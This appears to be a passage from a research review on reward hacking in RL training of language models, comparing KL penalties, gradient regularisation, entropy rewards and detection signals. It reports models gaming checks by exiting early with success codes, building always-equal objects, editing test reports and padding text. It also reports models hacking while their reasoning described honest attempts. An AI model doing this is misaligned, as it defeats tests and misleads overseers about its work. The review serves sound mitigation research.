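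Deng and colleagues attribute this to the higher chance of finding a rare exploit, although more responses per problem also change the size and noise of each update. They found that the starting rate alone did not determine the onset, since a policy that hacked more often at first sometimes took longer to reach 50%. Training on easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders, perhaps because it left the hard problems, where honest solutions are rare, until the end.

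### Experiments that vary regularisation directly

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the broadest test of the KL penalty on realistic exploits. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming contest problems. The models could cheat by exiting early with a success code, creating an object that counted as equal to anything, or changing the test report. The prompt described these tricks and told the model not to use them.

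The researchers used KL coefficients (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to hack with most of these coefficients, though one run with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to hack and then stopped. The KL formula predicts the general result. Even at β = 0.02, an exploit worth one point more than honest attempts would have to start with a probability below about 10^−22 to remain a minority of the model's attempts, and a prompt that describes the exploit makes it far more likely than that.

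The closest evidence on clip-higher comes from a second set of runs, in which the models were trained on synthetic documents about the exploits but got no hints in the prompt. To get these models to hack, Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration by raising both ε_high and the number of responses per problem. The two OLMo models then learned the exploits, but the two GPT-OSS models still didn't. This supports the view that exploration can encourage hacking. However, the researchers didn't report hacking rates for each change alone, so the contribution of clip-higher is unknown.

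None of these experiments isolates the effect of an entropy bonus or the sampling temperature. *SimHack* includes some runs with a KL coefficient of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.001, but reports no comparison of hacking between the two. A useful test would vary only the entropy coefficient or ε_high in a coding environment with a known loophole, with enough seeds to compare when hacking begins.

### Overoptimisation curves

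Researchers began measuring how KL divergence relates to reward hacking before RLVR became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The score from the training reward model kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score approximately followed

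gold score = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, for example, the gold score would peak at a divergence of about 106 nats and return to its starting level at about 786.

A KL penalty could stop a policy before it passed the peak in gold score, but so could ending training early. In those experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

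Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model makes extremely large errors often enough (a heavy-tailed error distribution), a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward with very little divergence from the original model and be no more useful than it. Suppose a useless response has a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken reward of 100,000. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 nats of divergence but increases the average reward by about 100. The reward models they tested seemed to have lighter tails. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 can't make such large errors, so the problem in RLVR is instead that β is small.

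Later work has looked for ways to raise the gold-score curve. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a range of KL coefficients on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. Larger coefficients kept the model closer to its starting point but limited exploration. The paper's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak gold score at a moderate divergence. The paper argues that the direction in which the policy moves matters more than the distance, which is what a KL penalty controls.

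### Gradient regularisation and trusted directions

An exploit may depend on a narrow quirk of the reward, such as a particular arrangement of brackets that confuses a judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed steering training away from such sharp peaks in the reward. Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective. To estimate the effect of this penalty, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient, and uses the difference between the two. The extra calculation increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

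They compared it with a KL penalty on the GSM8K mathematics problems, using either an exact rule or a small language model as the judge. The figures are true test accuracy:

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
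| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The last column contains some of the best evidence that a KL penalty can reduce the damage from hacking. Without regularisation, the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy, but with the KL penalty it improved by 18 points. The benefit was much smaller for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the penalty lowered that model's accuracy by eight points under the exact rule, which was harder to exploit. Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in all four cases. The smaller model's results are averages over three seeds, but the larger model's have no reported spread.

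Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty whose reference they periodically replaced with the current model. On the Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. At the optimum, replacing the reference is equivalent to weakening the penalty, but no fixed coefficient achieved the same gold score. Late in each interval between replacements, the gradient became smaller and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about the same with and without the replacements.

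The argument for gradient regularisation depends on hacked rewards having sharp peaks, and its mathematical version also requires continuous actions, which language models don't have. A loophole that works in many forms might produce a broad, flat region of high reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then favour the loophole.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found a case where gradient regularisation failed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a planted loophole and a KL coefficient of 0.001. With plain reinforcement learning, the model was exploiting the loophole within about 50 steps. After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.19 with plain training and 0.39 with gradient regularisation. After two passes, both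 had fallen to zero.

Their alternative begins with brief supervised training on clean examples. A singular value decomposition of the resulting weight changes gives the few directions that account for most of the change. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm keeps only the part of each gradient that lies in those directions. With five directions, the true reward was 0.518 after one pass and 0.529 after two. With one direction, the model did not come to rely on the loophole within 400 steps.

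The researchers describe this work as preliminary. The method needs clean training data, and keeping too few directions could prevent the model from learning skills that the clean examples don't cover. The projection also shrinks the gradient, because its weights on the directions add up to one. A comparison with a lower learning rate would help show whether smaller updates explain part of the delay.

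In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) replaced the token-level KL penalty with a penalty on unusual responses. Their reward model compresses each response into an internal representation and is trained to discard information that is irrelevant to human preferences. In this representation, hacked responses tended to lie far from the responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows with that distance, so a response can use unfamiliar wording without a large penalty as long as its representation remains ordinary. An exploit that the reward model represents as ordinary would also escape the penalty.

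### When certainty is the reward

Entropy can itself become a target for reward hacking. An entropy bonus that is too large can lead a model to fill its responses with nonsense, while a reward for low entropy can lead it to write overly predictable text. Agarwal and colleagues improved mathematics scores by rewarding low entropy, but a model can exploit such a reward, as happened in longer training on code.

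Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems using four measures of its certainty as the reward, including negative token-level entropy. At first this worked about as well as testing the programs. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 16.6% at step 30 with the entropy reward, compared with 15.4% at step 100 for GRPO with real tests, but then fell to 13.9% by step 160. With self-certainty, a measure of how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

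The models had learned to produce text that was easy to predict. By step 100, average response length had fallen from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 under the four certainty rewards, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO. Repetition increased, and words associated with reasoning became rarer.

Some runs instead ended with responses close to the limit of 8,192 tokens and almost no entropy. The reward is an average over tokens, so predictable padding can lower the average entropy even if the reasoning remains uncertain. If 500 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.6 nats and the model adds 7,500 repetitive tokens at 0.01 nats, the overall average falls to about 0.05 nats. Jin and colleagues associate the long responses with sampling 16 responses per problem and the short ones with sampling 8 or 12. But in their main results, responses were short at step 100 with the same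 default of 16, so the number of samples may not fully explain the difference.

Neither a higher sampling temperature nor a KL penalty solved the problem. Under the entropy reward, final accuracy was 12.8% at a temperature of 0.8 and 11.7% at 1.2. A KL coefficient of 0.005 prevented the very long responses, but the model wrote very short ones instead and finished at 12.7% accuracy. The penalty helped slightly with two of the other certainty measures. These comparisons are rough because many runs ended at different steps.

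Some of the damage lasted after the reward changed. When the researchers switched from self-certainty to GRPO at step 50, the model reached 15.1% within 40 steps, about the same as with GRPO from the start, but it reached only 12.0% when they switched at step 105. Models trained on the entropy reward recovered better, reaching 14.8% after a switch at step 105.

### Does entropy give early warning of hacking?

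An entropy curve is unlikely to show an exploit that is still rare. If a model uses an exploit in 1% of its responses, the choice between the exploit and an honest attempt contributes 0.056 nats to the entropy of the whole response. Over 500 tokens, that averages about 0.0001 nats per token, which would be too small to see on a training curve.

The wording of the exploit could have a larger effect on entropy. If honest responses average 0.3 nats per token and exploits of the same length average 0.05, average entropy falls to 0.175 once half the responses are exploits. But entropy often falls at least that much in training without any exploit, because the model puts more probability on correct answers. An exploit that can be worded in many ways could raise entropy instead. A sudden change in entropy is therefore a reason to read some responses, but it isn't enough to show that the model is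 reward hacking.

Jin and colleagues' experiments show a clear difference in entropy between gamed and ordinary rewards, but only after the gaming is far advanced. By step 100, one measure of entropy had fallen from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 under the certainty rewards, compared with 0.92 under GRPO. This contrast doesn't carry over to other exploits, because the certainty rewards favoured a low value of this measure.

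Other statistics have similar limits. In Prime Intellect's runs, the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeover, which the company defined as the point where half the responses contained the word. The variance of any yes-or-no outcome is highest at 50%, so the peak had to occur at about that time and could give little warning. The size of the gradient may be more useful, and measuring it doesn't require the correct answers. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with a language-model judge, it rose as hacking began and true accuracy fell, although the rise did not clearly precede the hacking.

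Miao and colleagues count how many responses are statistical outliers in their reward model's internal representation. A response is an outlier if fewer than 1% of responses from before reinforcement learning would be expected to be at least as unusual. They suggest stopping training when the share of outliers grows too large. This tests for unfamiliar behaviour more directly than average entropy does, although the threshold relies on the representations following a normal distribution.

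Reading the model's written reasoning can also reveal an exploit, but a KL penalty may make this less reliable. In the runs by Golechha and colleagues, models with a higher KL coefficient more often hacked while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. The researchers illustrate this with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model at coefficients of 0 and 0.02. A plausible explanation is that the penalty applies to every token, while the test reward depends only on the program. The model can then avoid most of the penalty by keeping its usual reasoning and changing only the code.

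Tracking hacking itself has given better forecasts. The *SimHack* simulator learns from labelled responses how a reward for an exploit on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. They also used the simulator to order training problems, which delayed hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. This approach requires a detector for the exploit, so it can't be used to predict one that nobody has recognised.
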